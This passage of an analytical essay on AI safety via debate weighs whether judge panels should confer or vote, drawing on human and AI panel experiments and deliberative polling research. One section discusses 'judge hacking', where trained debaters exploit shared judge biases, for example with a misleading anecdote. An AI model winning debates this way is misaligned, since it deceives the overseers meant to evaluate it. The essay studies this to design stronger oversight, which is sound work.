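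The judges who conferred with each other used text chat rooms. The published percentages correspond to 127 judges, of whom 66 were right before the debate, 80 after it and 79 after conferring. Only 13 changed their answer after conferring, six from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Treating the judges as independent gives a rough margin of error for the effect of conferring, from about 6 percentage points worse to 5 better. The experiment therefore suggests that a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

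These judges had little to teach each other, because none was an expert and everyone in a room had read the same transcript. On the logic problems that Mercier and Claidière used, one person who saw the answer could prove it to the rest, but a judge who doubts a debater's account of 1970s aviation policy cannot prove it wrong in the same way. Judges might learn more from each other if the group included someone with relevant experience, such as a retired pilot, or met for an hour.

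The judges' average confidence rose from 56 to 66 after the debate and to 71 after conferring. No one in the experiment answered a third time without conferring, so some of the last increase might have occurred anyway. Before the judges conferred, the more confident ones were more often right. Those who were at least 75 percent confident after the debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all the judges in that analysis.

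### Why the votes do not beat the conversations

Voting seems to do better in the table, especially when confident judges count for more. But Carro and colleagues assembled the 72 voting panels of three afterwards, from the answers of people who had read the same debate in different parts of the experiment. For those who later conferred, the researchers used the answers they had given before talking.

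The researchers also scored each voting panel once, by its majority, but scored people who conferred one by one. Taking a majority raises accuracy by itself when judges are right more than half the time. Across the three conditions that supplied the voters, 58.6 percent of judges were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 62.8 percent of the time, and the assembled panels did so 62.5 percent of the time.

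Majority voting would also help judges who had conferred. If 62.2 percent of them are right and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 68 percent of the time. If the judges in each group always agree, the majority is right 62.2 percent of the time. Real groups probably fall somewhere in between, so their majority votes could easily match or beat those of the assembled panels.

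Scoring by majority also made the gain from the debate look larger. Among the 216 people in the voting panels, accuracy rose by 13 points when counted person by person but by 19 points when counted by majority. Most of them were wrong before the debate, so the starting accuracy was lower when counted by majority than when counted person by person.

Weighting votes by confidence helped even less than it appears to in the table. It gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

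A fair test would compare the majority vote in each chat room before and after conferring. The experiment collected the private answers this requires, so the comparison mainly requires a new analysis of existing data. The existing figures support the narrower conclusion that three to ten minutes of conversation did not visibly improve accuracy beyond what people had learned from the debate.

### Judges who begin with strong beliefs

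A developer with a panel on kidney sales would have to expect judges with firm opinions, which few people have about exascale computing. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested such judges on COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

The judges were 68 people chosen from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. They decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In other sessions, the judge heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time.

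Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64.2 to 71.1 percent among people with mainstream views and from 62.0 to 69.0 percent among sceptics. Its advantage over a single adviser was larger for mainstream judges, at 15 points compared with 5 for sceptics, mostly because the adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer often talked them out of a correct initial answer.

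This is encouraging for a mixed panel, since judges with opposed beliefs can both learn from the same transcript. But each judge worked alone, and the study does not show whether sceptics and their opponents would have kept those gains after arguing with each other. The study also used claims that scientific papers could settle. A sceptic can accept that surgical masks filter better without changing their mind about mask mandates.

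### What AI panels did when they conferred

Carro and colleagues also ran thousands of AI panels on the same debates. They told each AI judge to hold a true or a false belief about the topic and gave one side a one-judge majority, either two to one or four to three. The judges on a uniform panel were all copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Those on a diverse panel came from a pool of five models from three companies, and each was given an invented identity with traits such as a religion and a political affiliation. Judges exchanged their main points, replied to one another and then gave a final answer.

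Under a consensus rule, uniform panels of three became less accurate. A correct majority existed in 49.0 percent of panels before discussion, and 44.0 percent agreed on the correct answer afterwards. Almost all of the decline occurred in panels where most judges had been assigned the true belief.

The scoring of hung panels may explain much of this drop. About 4 percent of the panels (about 16 of 386) never agreed, and the researchers counted them as wrong even though they had not adopted a false answer. The number of correct panels fell by only 19. Some of the 16 may already have had a wrong majority, so the published figures do not show exactly how much the scoring contributed.

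When the judges did not have to agree, the effect of conferring depended on the panel's makeup. In diverse panels of seven, the share of judges with the right answer rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent after discussion. In uniform panels of seven, it fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a change that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The diverse panels had been at 61.3 percent before they read the debate, so half of their gain from discussion recovered accuracy they had lost while reading.

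Judges in the minority were much more likely than those in the majority to change their answer during discussion. In uniform panels of three with no consensus rule, 25 percent of minority judges did so, compared with 8 percent of majority judges. With a consensus rule, the figures were 54 and 5 percent. A gap is expected when a panel has to agree, but there was also one when judges were free to dissent.

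The results also allow a rough test for group polarization. If a judge who picks the true statement counts as 1 and a judge who picks the false one counts as 0, the panel's average opinion is the share of its judges who are correct. The table applies the measure of polarization to the published averages for each type of panel, but individual panels may have moved differently.

| Panel | Belief assigned to the majority | Average after the debate | Average after conferring | Polarization |
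|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | True | 0.67 | 0.69 | +0.02 |
| Uniform, three judges | False | 0.34 | 0.31 | +0.03 |
| Uniform, seven judges | True | 0.57 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Uniform, seven judges | False | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Diverse, three judges | True | 0.72 | 0.79 | +0.07 |
| Diverse, three judges | False | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Diverse, seven judges | True | 0.63 | 0.72 | +0.09 |
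| Diverse, seven judges | False | 0.53 | 0.57 | +0.04 |

Six of the eight averages moved outward, as Sunstein's law predicts. But the uniform panels of three moved toward the majority's side even when it was wrong, while the diverse panels moved only toward the true statement. In the bottom row, most judges had been told to hold a false belief, yet slightly more than half chose the true statement after the debate, and conferring increased that share.

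Polarization therefore looks like learning in the diverse panels and like conformity in the small uniform ones. An observer without the answer key would have seen the same movement toward the extremes in both. This supports Luskin and colleagues' argument that polarization alone is not evidence of bad deliberation.

It is less clear why diversity helped. The diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both their models and the judges' invented identities, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some models may also have had more knowledge of the topics, or resisted the false belief they were given, and then shared their knowledge during discussion. The researchers did not test diverse panels without discussion, so the results don't show whether the same judges would have done as well without it.

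### Other experiments with AI panels

Much of the other research on AI panels uses the word "debate" differently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes debate in front of a judge from multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a problem and often take a majority vote. These models are more like judges who confer than like debaters, and none is assigned to defend the other answer.

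The results of this research are mixed. Carro and colleagues summarize *Voting or Consensus?*, a 2025 paper by Lars Kaesberg and others that compared ways for AI models to reach a joint decision. Voting improved performance by 13.2 percent on reasoning tasks, and consensus improved it by 2.8 percent on knowledge tasks. Adding models generally improved performance, but adding rounds of discussion reduced it.

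Vaarunay Kaushal and Taranveer Singh (2025) were more pessimistic about deliberation in a paper also called *DeliberationBench*, which is unrelated to the study by Hewitt and colleagues. According to Carro and colleagues, Kaushal and Singh found that picking the best single answer worked far better than any form of deliberation they tried.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether an answer was correct. Neither voting nor discussion improved their accuracy much. The best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. The strongest models made mostly the same mistakes, so voting corrected few of them. Discussion was worse than voting, and no group that conferred was as accurate as its strongest member.

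In these experiments, discussion tends to fail when the models resemble each other or when one already knows most of what the others could contribute. The same conditions could weaken a human panel. But all the tasks had correct answers, and comparing a panel with its best single judge makes sense only for such questions. On a question like kidney sales, replacing a panel with its most capable member would discard the other members' values, which were the reason for having a panel.

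### Why AI judges may not stand in for people

The experiments give several reasons to doubt that results from testing panel procedures on AI judges would carry over to people, although a developer would save a great deal of money by choosing a procedure for people this way.

People and AI models responded differently to the same debates. People who judged alone and began with a false belief about the topic were 20 percent accurate before the debate and 44 percent accurate after it. Claude Sonnet 4, to which Carro and colleagues assigned false beliefs, fell from 13 to 8 percent. Other models did better, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 4 to 20 percent, so the choice of model could determine whether debate seems to correct mistakes or entrench them.

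People became more confident after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 became less confident. In the uniform AI panels, judges' confidence after conferring no longer indicated whether their answers were right. A rule for weighting votes by confidence might therefore work for one kind of judge and fail for the other.

Argument order also strongly affected small models. Llama 3.1, with no assigned belief, picked the true statement 83 percent of the time when the argument for it came first and 42 percent when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order. A developer who used the smaller model could mistake an effect of argument order for an effect of the procedure.

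The greatest difficulty for research on polarization is that the AI judges' starting opinions were assigned. The researchers told each judge to answer from a given point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict for models. How far a judge moves may then depend on how the model balances them, whereas a person's resistance comes from their experience, their loyalties and how they want to appear to others.

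Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for people. That accuracy is useful to a developer who wants correct answers about COVID-19, but a judge that avoids human mistakes is a poor model of how a human panel would divide. On contested values there is no accuracy to gain, so an AI judge would be useful mostly for its resemblance to people.

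AI panels are still a cheap way to find problems, such as the scoring of hung panels and the effect of argument order, before a developer pays hundreds of people. But only studies with human participants can provide evidence about how people influence each other.

### Panels as a defence against judge hacking

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not trained against their judges. Training rewards a debater for whatever wins, including tricks that exploit a judge's errors. Researchers call this exploitation judge hacking, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models leads to it by default unless the developer restricts the debaters.

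In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue, according to Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. A jury whose members share a bias would not reduce it, however large the jury. The paper leaves open how to use judges' confidence, how much diversity a jury needs, whether its members should deliberate, and whether people and AI models should sit together.

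Some arithmetic shows why diversity matters more than size. Suppose a debater in the kidney debate tells a misleading story about one happy seller, and it fools 90 percent of people with no medical background but only 20 percent of nurses. If judges vote separately and independently, the story wins over the majority of a panel as follows:

| Panel of five | Chance that the story fools a majority |
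|---|---|
| Five judges without medical training | 99% |
| Four without medical training, one nurse | 96% |
| Two without medical training, three nurses | 41% |

When judges vote separately, one nurse among them barely changes the result. Conferring could help most in this case, but only if a lone judge with a good reason can persuade a majority.

The evidence on that point is not reassuring. In uniform AI panels, whether minority judges switched depended mostly on how many judges opposed them, not on who was right. In diverse panels of seven, 28 percent of minority judges with a false belief switched, compared with 11 percent of those with a true one. Among the people who conferred, about as many abandoned the right answer as adopted it. None of these groups included someone with expertise like the nurse's, so the case that most favours conferring has not been properly tested.

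People share weaknesses that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that slanted rhetoric shifted the verdicts of people judging alone toward whichever side used it.

A jury also has to withstand the worst argument a debater can find. Training can search through thousands of arguments and keep those that fool most of the panel, so a procedure that looks safe on average may still fail. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their results are evidence about the average case. A stronger test would train debaters against each kind of panel and compare how often they fool each one.

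### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies had people confer about a debate over contested values. Carro and colleagues say that debate experiments have relied mostly on questions with known answers, and cite one exception, their own 2025 study of whether AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. They left questions that have no answer key to a separate paper, because a change of opinion on such a question would not show that anyone had judged better. UK AISI, in its question about discussion among raters, also assumes that a right answer exists.

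An experiment on contested values does not have to settle which verdict is better in order to be useful. It could first measure how conferring changes the verdict. Judges would read an AI debate on a question such as kidney sales, rate the answer privately from 0 to 1, and then go at random into one of these conditions:

| Condition | What judges do before the final private rating | What the comparison would reveal |
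|---|---|---|
| Separate | Reread the debate alone for ten minutes | How much ratings change without conferring |
| Conferring | Talk for ten minutes in panels of five, with no duty to agree | The effect of conferring |
| Consensus | Talk for ten minutes and try to agree on one rating | The effect of having to agree |
| Moderated | Talk for ten minutes with a moderator and written rules | Whether the Finnish results extend to AI debates |

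The separate condition, which Carro and colleagues lacked, would show how much of any change came from having more time or from imprecise first ratings. The developer should also group these judges into panels of five, without having them talk, using the same method as for the judges who do talk, so that both sets of panels have comparable starting averages.

A further group of panels could read only the question before conferring, to test the effect of the two-sided transcript.

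The experiment would need panels that begin on both sides of the same question. If every panel in a study starts in favour of kidney sales and becomes more favourable, the cause could be group polarization or simply better arguments for that side. With panels on both sides, the researchers could fit this equation in each condition:

Change in panel's average = c + k × (starting average − 0.5)

Here c is the pull of the subject, which moves all panels in the same direction, and k is the tendency to move away from the midpoint. A positive k means polarization and a negative k means moderation. Suppose panels that start at 0.60 end at 0.57, and panels that start at 0.40 end at 0.33. Then c is −0.05 and k is +0.2, so the subject pulls all panels against legal sale and the panels also polarize slightly. A researcher who looked only at the panels that began at 0.60 would have reported moderation.

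Imprecise first ratings make k look more negative than it is, just as they may have exaggerated moderation in the Deliberative Polls. The separate condition would have the same problem, so the researchers should subtract k in that condition from k in the panels that talked. In this example, if k is +0.2 for the panels that talked and −0.1 for judges who only reread the debate, the effect of conferring is +0.3.

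The size of the experiment depends on how small an effect matters. Suppose the change in a panel's average has a standard deviation of 0.10 from one panel to another. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two conditions at the usual significance level, the researchers would need roughly these numbers:

| Difference in polarization to detect | Panels of five per condition | Judges per condition |
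|---|---|---|
| 0.06, typical of the older laboratory studies | 44 | 220 |
| 0.03, the effect of moderation and rules in Finland | 175 | 875 |
| 0.02, the average moderation in the 21 Deliberative Polls | 392 | 1,960 |

An experiment comparing judges who confer with judges who vote separately could therefore detect a typical laboratory shift with 440 people, fewer than Carro and colleagues recruited. The same experiment would need nearly 4,000 people to detect an effect as small as the average in the Deliberative Polls.

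These figures cover only one question, which would not be enough. A good set would include some questions that divide the public evenly and others on which it leans heavily one way, since random panels are more like-minded on the second kind. Each question also needs several debates, with each side going first in half of them. Otherwise the effect of a single memorable line, or of speaking first, could be mistaken for an effect of conferring.

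The researchers should keep every private rating and a record of each conversation. They could use the ratings to calculate polarization, homogenization and domination, and to work out the verdict under any voting rule. The records would show whether judges changed their ratings after hearing a new reason or after learning that they were outnumbered.

Showing the same debates to AI panels whose first ratings matched those of the human panels would cost little more. If the AI panels' ratings then shifted as the human panels' did, on questions the researchers had not used to adjust the AI panels, developers would have some grounds for using AI judges in later tests.

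## When a changed verdict is a better one, if no answer can be checked

If such an experiment found that conferring moves kidney panels from 0.60 to 0.50 on average, the developer would know how far the verdict had shifted, but not which number to train on. On a question of fact, the better vote is the one closer to the truth, but choosing between the earlier and later votes on kidney sales requires some other standard.

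### What a judge would think with unlimited time

The most ambitious standard is closeness to a judge's full-consideration attitude, the opinion she would hold with unlimited information and reflection. The researchers who analysed the 21 Deliberative Polls take this to be the opinion that best fits a person's own values and interests, so two judges can have different ones without either being mistaken. They measure how appropriate an opinion is for the person who holds it:

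Appropriateness = 1 − |current opinion − full-consideration attitude|

Suppose a judge rates legal kidney sales at 0.70 but would settle on 0.40 if she heard and weighed everything. Her rating has an appropriateness of 0.70. If conferring moves her rating to 0.50, its appropriateness rises to 0.90, so her later vote is better.

A panel's average can be right even when its members are wrong. If one judge is at 0.3 but would settle on 0.7, and another is at 0.7 but would settle on 0.3, their average is 0.5 either way. This doesn't affect a developer who trains only on the average, but one who wants to learn which values lead to which answer would draw the wrong conclusion.

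Nobody can observe these attitudes, and on a hard question a judge may not have one. However long she reflects, she might settle on a different view if she starts by thinking about liberty than if she starts with poverty. So a developer has to rely on indirect signs that judges changed their votes for good reasons.

### When the considered view is the extreme one

How extreme a verdict is doesn't show whether it is better than the one it replaced. Suppose judges of an AI debate must decide whether a hospital may take a kidney from a prisoner who refuses to give one. The panel might start at 0.15 because a couple of judges see the kidney as repayment of a debt to society. Then someone asks what else the state could take on the same grounds, and the panel ends at 0.02. The panel has polarized by 0.13, yet most people would call 0.02 the considered view. If a confident judge had instead talked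 the panel up to 0.30, its verdict would have become more moderate but worse.

Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, found that the same people's views moved in both directions over one weekend. The occasion was the first Deliberative Poll, in which 301 people from across Britain met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. The table shows average support for five kinds of policy, on the 0-to-1 scale, and how many of the 20 small groups moved toward the extreme they already leaned to.

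| Policy | Before | After | Groups that polarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter and more certain punishment | 0.60 | 0.54 | 2 |
| Tackling social causes, such as poor discipline in schools | 0.79 | 0.84 | 20 |
| More power and resources for the police | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Weaker legal protections for suspects | 0.45 | 0.41 | 18 |
| More self-protection, such as neighbourhood watch | 0.70 | 0.66 | 6 |

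Each subject probably moved most groups in one direction, as immigration did in the Finnish experiment. If polarization were instead a symptom of bad discussion, every group would have to have discussed social causes badly and the police well.

### Learning or persuasion

Knowledge is the easiest standard to measure. A developer can give judges a short quiz before and after they confer, and prefer the later vote if the judges who learned most are the ones who changed their votes.

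The people in Manchester did learn about crime. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent, and the average score on four questions about the legal system rose from 53 to 71 percent. Scores on general political questions did not improve.

Luskin and colleagues then found that knowledge predicted changes of opinion on four of the five kinds of policy, allowing for how far each person had started from the rest of their group. People who answered all seven knowledge questions correctly at the end moved 0.07 to 0.10 further in the general direction of change than people who answered none, which is a large difference because the average shifts were only 0.03 to 0.06. The group's starting opinion also had a significant effect on two of the five.

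The test used final scores instead of gains. Someone who starts with six of seven answers right can gain only one point on the quiz, even if they learn more than anyone else over the weekend. But a final score also includes what people knew before they arrived, so the result does not isolate learning. The poll also had no randomly assigned control group.

In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) examined what people said to each other and reached a different conclusion. In January 2004, 264 Americans in 15 groups met online for five one-hour discussions of issues such as the Iraq war and free trade. They could hear but not see one another. Software and human coders recorded whom each statement in the transcripts addressed and whether it gave a reason. About 89 percent of the statements addressed to a particular person gave a reason, compared with 69 percent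 of those addressed to the whole group.

On all four issues that Westwood tested in detail, people moved in a liberal direction when more liberal members gave them reasons. Each such statement was associated with a shift of 0.05 to 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. Reasons from more conservative members were associated with a conservative shift of about 0.02 on three of the issues. Gains in knowledge barely predicted shifts in opinion.

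The two results conflict less than they seem. Westwood measured gains in knowledge, a measure the Manchester team had rejected as misleading. Most of the general knowledge questions in the 2004 poll asked where presidential candidates stood, and learning a candidate's position is no reason to change one's mind about trade. Westwood also points out that people already had firm views on these national issues, whereas most Deliberative Polls deal with less familiar ones. Kidney sales are unfamiliar to most people, so learning might matter more there.

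Westwood's study also leaves open whether the reasons themselves persuaded people. Westwood counted only statements that gave a reason, so the analysis can't show that statements without one would have worked less well. Westwood also assumed that speakers argued for their own side, and a spot check of 100 statements supported this. Speakers may also have directed their arguments at members who were already wavering.

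A newer study, *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), compares different qualities of argument. It covers 6,232 statements by 617 students in 116 online groups, who discussed American political and economic reforms, including several of the proposals that Khan and Siu studied. A language model rated how far each statement supported the proposal (from 0 to 2), how well it backed up its point (from 1 to 5), and how new its content was (also from 1 to 5).

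Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward it. If one group's statements were half a point more supportive than another's, its average opinion rose by about 0.08 more on the 0-to-1 scale. When the statements were also one point better justified than average, the difference was about 0.10. Novelty made no significant difference, which fits poorly with the theory that groups shift because members hear arguments that are new to them. But the estimate is imprecise, and novelty could matter almost as much as justification.

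The pattern also held among people who did not speak about the proposal, so speakers voicing opinions they had already changed can't be the whole explanation. But the event had no control group, and the briefing materials could have influenced both what people said and what the silent members came to think.

For a developer, the main problem is how the study defined justification. The model rated statements highly if they included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a moving story about one happy kidney seller would count as good justification even if that seller was very untypical. These studies are evidence that people respond to reasons, or to what sounds like reasons, but not that the reasons were good.

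### Whether people changed places

Goyal and colleagues also propose a way to tell reconsideration from drift. If everyone on a panel moves 0.1 toward legal sale, the judges keep their order, from the most opposed to the most in favour. If some judges are persuaded and others are not, the order changes. Kendall's τ measures this by comparing every pair of people:

τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that reverse

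Suppose three judges start at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the most opposed one moves from 0.3 to 0.6. One of the three pairs has switched order, so τ is 0.33.

In Meta's 2022 forum, the median τ across 71 questions was 0.248 for the 6,342 people who deliberated and 0.296 for the 6,101 who only answered the surveys. About 38 percent of pairs changed order after deliberation, compared with 35 percent without it. In the 2023 forum, the figures were 34 and 31 percent. Deliberation reordered opinions on nearly every question, but it added only about three percentage points to the reordering that happens when people answer a survey twice.

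Goyal and colleagues regard the extra reordering as a sign of genuine reconsideration. But a discussion would also reorder the judges if it confused them, or if a trick in it worked on only some of them.

### Values, time, other panels and the losing side

A more direct check is whether votes fit the judges' values. Before judges read the debate, the developer could ask them how much they care about personal liberty, protecting the poor and saving lives. If conferring helps them see what a policy would do, their votes should follow those priorities more closely.

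A judge's vote can also fit her values closely because she refuses to learn. Mendelberg's review of research on group discussion, *The Deliberative Citizen* (2002), describes an experiment in which people with strong views on capital punishment read two studies of whether it deters crime. They used the studies to support what they already thought and became more committed to it. Similarly, a judge who ignores evidence that sellers regret the operation because she values liberty still votes in line with her values. Discussion might also change the values themselves. We can't tell from the Manchester poll whether it did, because the organizers expected little change and asked about values only beforehand.

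Whether a changed vote lasts for weeks helps to distinguish judges who were persuaded from judges who went along. Mendelberg separates compliance, in which people give way in public but keep their own view, from conversion, which tends to be private and lasting. But the opinions that faded after America in One Room may have been well considered, and a misleading story can stay in the mind for years. A developer could ask judges to reread the debate three weeks later and vote again. Judges who had forgotten a reason might recover it, while those who had deferred to a colleague would have less cause to return to the changed vote. This is a conjecture, since rereading would not bring back reasons that came from the conversation.

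Another sign is agreement between panels that heard the same debate. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the averages of random panels of five will have a standard deviation of about 0.11 before anyone confers. If that falls to 0.06 afterwards, something common to the panels, perhaps the better argument, has moved them toward the same rating. If it rises to 0.18, the outcome depends more on who was on the panel.

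However, questions with answer keys show that this sign can fail. In the 2017 Buenos Aires experiment, discussion moved groups further apart but made their answers less biased. Panels can also agree because their members share a prejudice.

The last standard is whether the people who lose accept the result. After the final vote, the developer could ask judges on the losing side whether the others had considered their reasons fairly. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) cites research in which a unanimity rule made people more likely to see a decision as legitimate. But people can accept a verdict because they are used to losing. In a debate on kidney sales, the patients and possible sellers, who have the most at stake, may also not be on the panel.

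### Whose arguments count

If some judges do most of the talking, a changed verdict may reflect their status more than their reasons. According to Mendelberg's review, three members of a typical twelve-person jury make more than half of the statements, and more than a fifth of jurors say almost nothing. Jurors with better jobs and more education talk more, and the other jurors wrongly think they are more accurate.

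Karpowitz and colleagues tested how this works for women and men. They randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with anywhere from no women to five, and to majority or unanimous rule. The groups discussed how to redistribute money that members would earn later, for 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. With equal participation, each member would speak for 20 percent of the time. These are the average shares in the mixed groups, in percent:

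| Women in the group | Each woman, majority rule | Each man, majority rule | Each woman, unanimity | Each man, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 21.8 | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 17.6 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 25.5 | 17.3 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 17.8 | 28.9 |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke much less than her share. Under unanimity, she came close to her share, while a lone man spoke far more than his. Members who talked more also seemed more influential to the others. Under majority rule, no group with a lone woman named her its most influential member.

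In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that interruptions were part of the reason. When women were few and the group decided by majority rule, they received more negative interruptions than positive ones while speaking, and those women then lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's.

These findings may be compatible with the 21 Deliberative Polls, which showed little domination, because the experiments measured who spoke and who seemed influential, not whose preferences won. Men can dominate a conversation without shifting its outcome if their opinions are much like the women's. Unlike the polls, the experimental groups also had no moderator and had to reach a decision. All the participants in the experiment were white and non-Hispanic, so the figures may differ for other people.

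A debate panel could resemble either. If half the public are women, about 47 percent of random panels of five will have one or two women. Majority rule worked against women when they were in the minority like this. Requiring unanimity would help them be heard but would bring back the pressure to agree. A moderator or a speaking queue is safer, and the developer can check the transcripts to see how evenly the judges spoke.

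Mendelberg cites mock juries in which jurors mostly exchanged information when they set compensation, which is largely a matter of fact, but responded mostly to social pressure when they set punitive damages, which depend more on values. She therefore recommends deliberation for questions of fact and other methods for questions of value. A developer could apply this by having the kidney panel discuss only the debaters' factual claims and then vote privately, but judges would find it hard to discuss whether poor sellers have a real choice without discussing values.

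### When a debater is more persuasive than right

Suppose a debater wins support with the story of the happy seller, which is true but untypical, and each judge has a 20 percent chance of seeing the problem. What conferring does to a panel of five depends on what happens when one or two doubters face a majority:

- If the judges vote separately, the debater's average vote share is 0.80.
- If outnumbered doubters always give way and a majority of doubters always prevails, it rises to 0.94.
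- If a single doubter always persuades the rest, it falls to 0.33.

Under these assumptions, conferring protects the panel only if outnumbered doubters win more than about 23 percent of the time and give way the rest of the time. No experiment has measured how often they win when the debate is about contested values. In factual debates, people who conferred abandoned right answers about as often as they adopted them.

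Experiments by Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues, described by Mendelberg, suggest why doubters might struggle. In groups of three, the most influential members were those who had the most arguments in common with the others, whatever the arguments' quality. When such a person was in a minority of one, they converted the other two about two-thirds of the time. On a debate panel, every judge knows the debaters' arguments, so a judge who repeats them may carry more weight than a nurse who describes what she has seen on the ward. This is an inference from criminal cases and parole decisions, and nobody has tested it on AI debates.

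Most of the standards would miss a trick that works on everyone:

| Standard | What the developer would see if every panel believed the story |
|---|---|
| Knowledge gained | Higher scores, if the quiz covers facts from the story |
| Fit with values | Possibly a closer fit, since the story gives people who value liberty a reason to vote yes |
| Persistence | Stable votes, for as long as judges remember the story |
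| Agreement between panels | More agreement |
| Acceptance by the losing side | Few losers left to object |

A developer could look for tricks more directly by telling judges what the winning debater left out, such as how many sellers regret the operation, and letting them vote again. Half the judges would hear this after the first ballot and half after the second. If fewer judges changed their votes when they heard it after conferring, conferring would have brought judges closer to what they would think with more information. The test works only for omissions the developer knows about.

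### The case for recording what people think now

Another view is that none of these standards matter, because a verdict should record what the public thinks today. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) quote an early version from George Gallup, the pioneer of opinion polling. Gallup argued in 1939 that newspapers and radio already brought leaders' views to the public, and that polls could now reveal the public's response. He said that the media and polls had together created "a town meeting on a national scale".

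Applied to AI, the argument is that a system that serves people as they are should learn from the opinions they actually hold. A fully informed public does not exist, and any attempt to approximate one gives power to whoever writes the briefing and runs the discussion. On this view, if conferring moves the panel from 0.60 to 0.50, the verdict has become less accurate by 0.10.

Fishkin and Luskin usually reply that many present opinions are too thin to be worth recording. The Manchester results support this only in part. Between the two surveys, 42 percent of participants changed their answer on the death penalty and 55 percent on whether to end the presumption of innocence, yet the average answers to both questions barely moved. When individual changes cancel out like this, a verdict based on the average is the same before and after, and Gallup's method would have worked just as well. But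 the average did change significantly on 35 of the 52 questions, so on most questions a poll of present opinion would have given a different result.

A supporter of separate votes may not want to accept this argument, because it also counts against the debate itself. Judges who read an AI debate no longer think what the public thinks, whether or not they confer. Someone who regards every change of opinion as distortion should therefore object to the debate too, and train the system on an ordinary survey instead.

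A supporter of separate votes can answer that every judge reads the same debate, whereas judges who confer are also influenced by whichever colleagues they happen to get. Averaging over many panels removes much of this random variation, but not the effect of a pressure that most panels share. To measure how much each step changes opinion, the developer could put the kidney question to a third sample of people without giving them anything to read. If they average 0.70, separate readers 0.60 and panels that confer 0.50, then the debate has moved opinion 0.10 from the public's present view, and conferring has moved it another 0.10.
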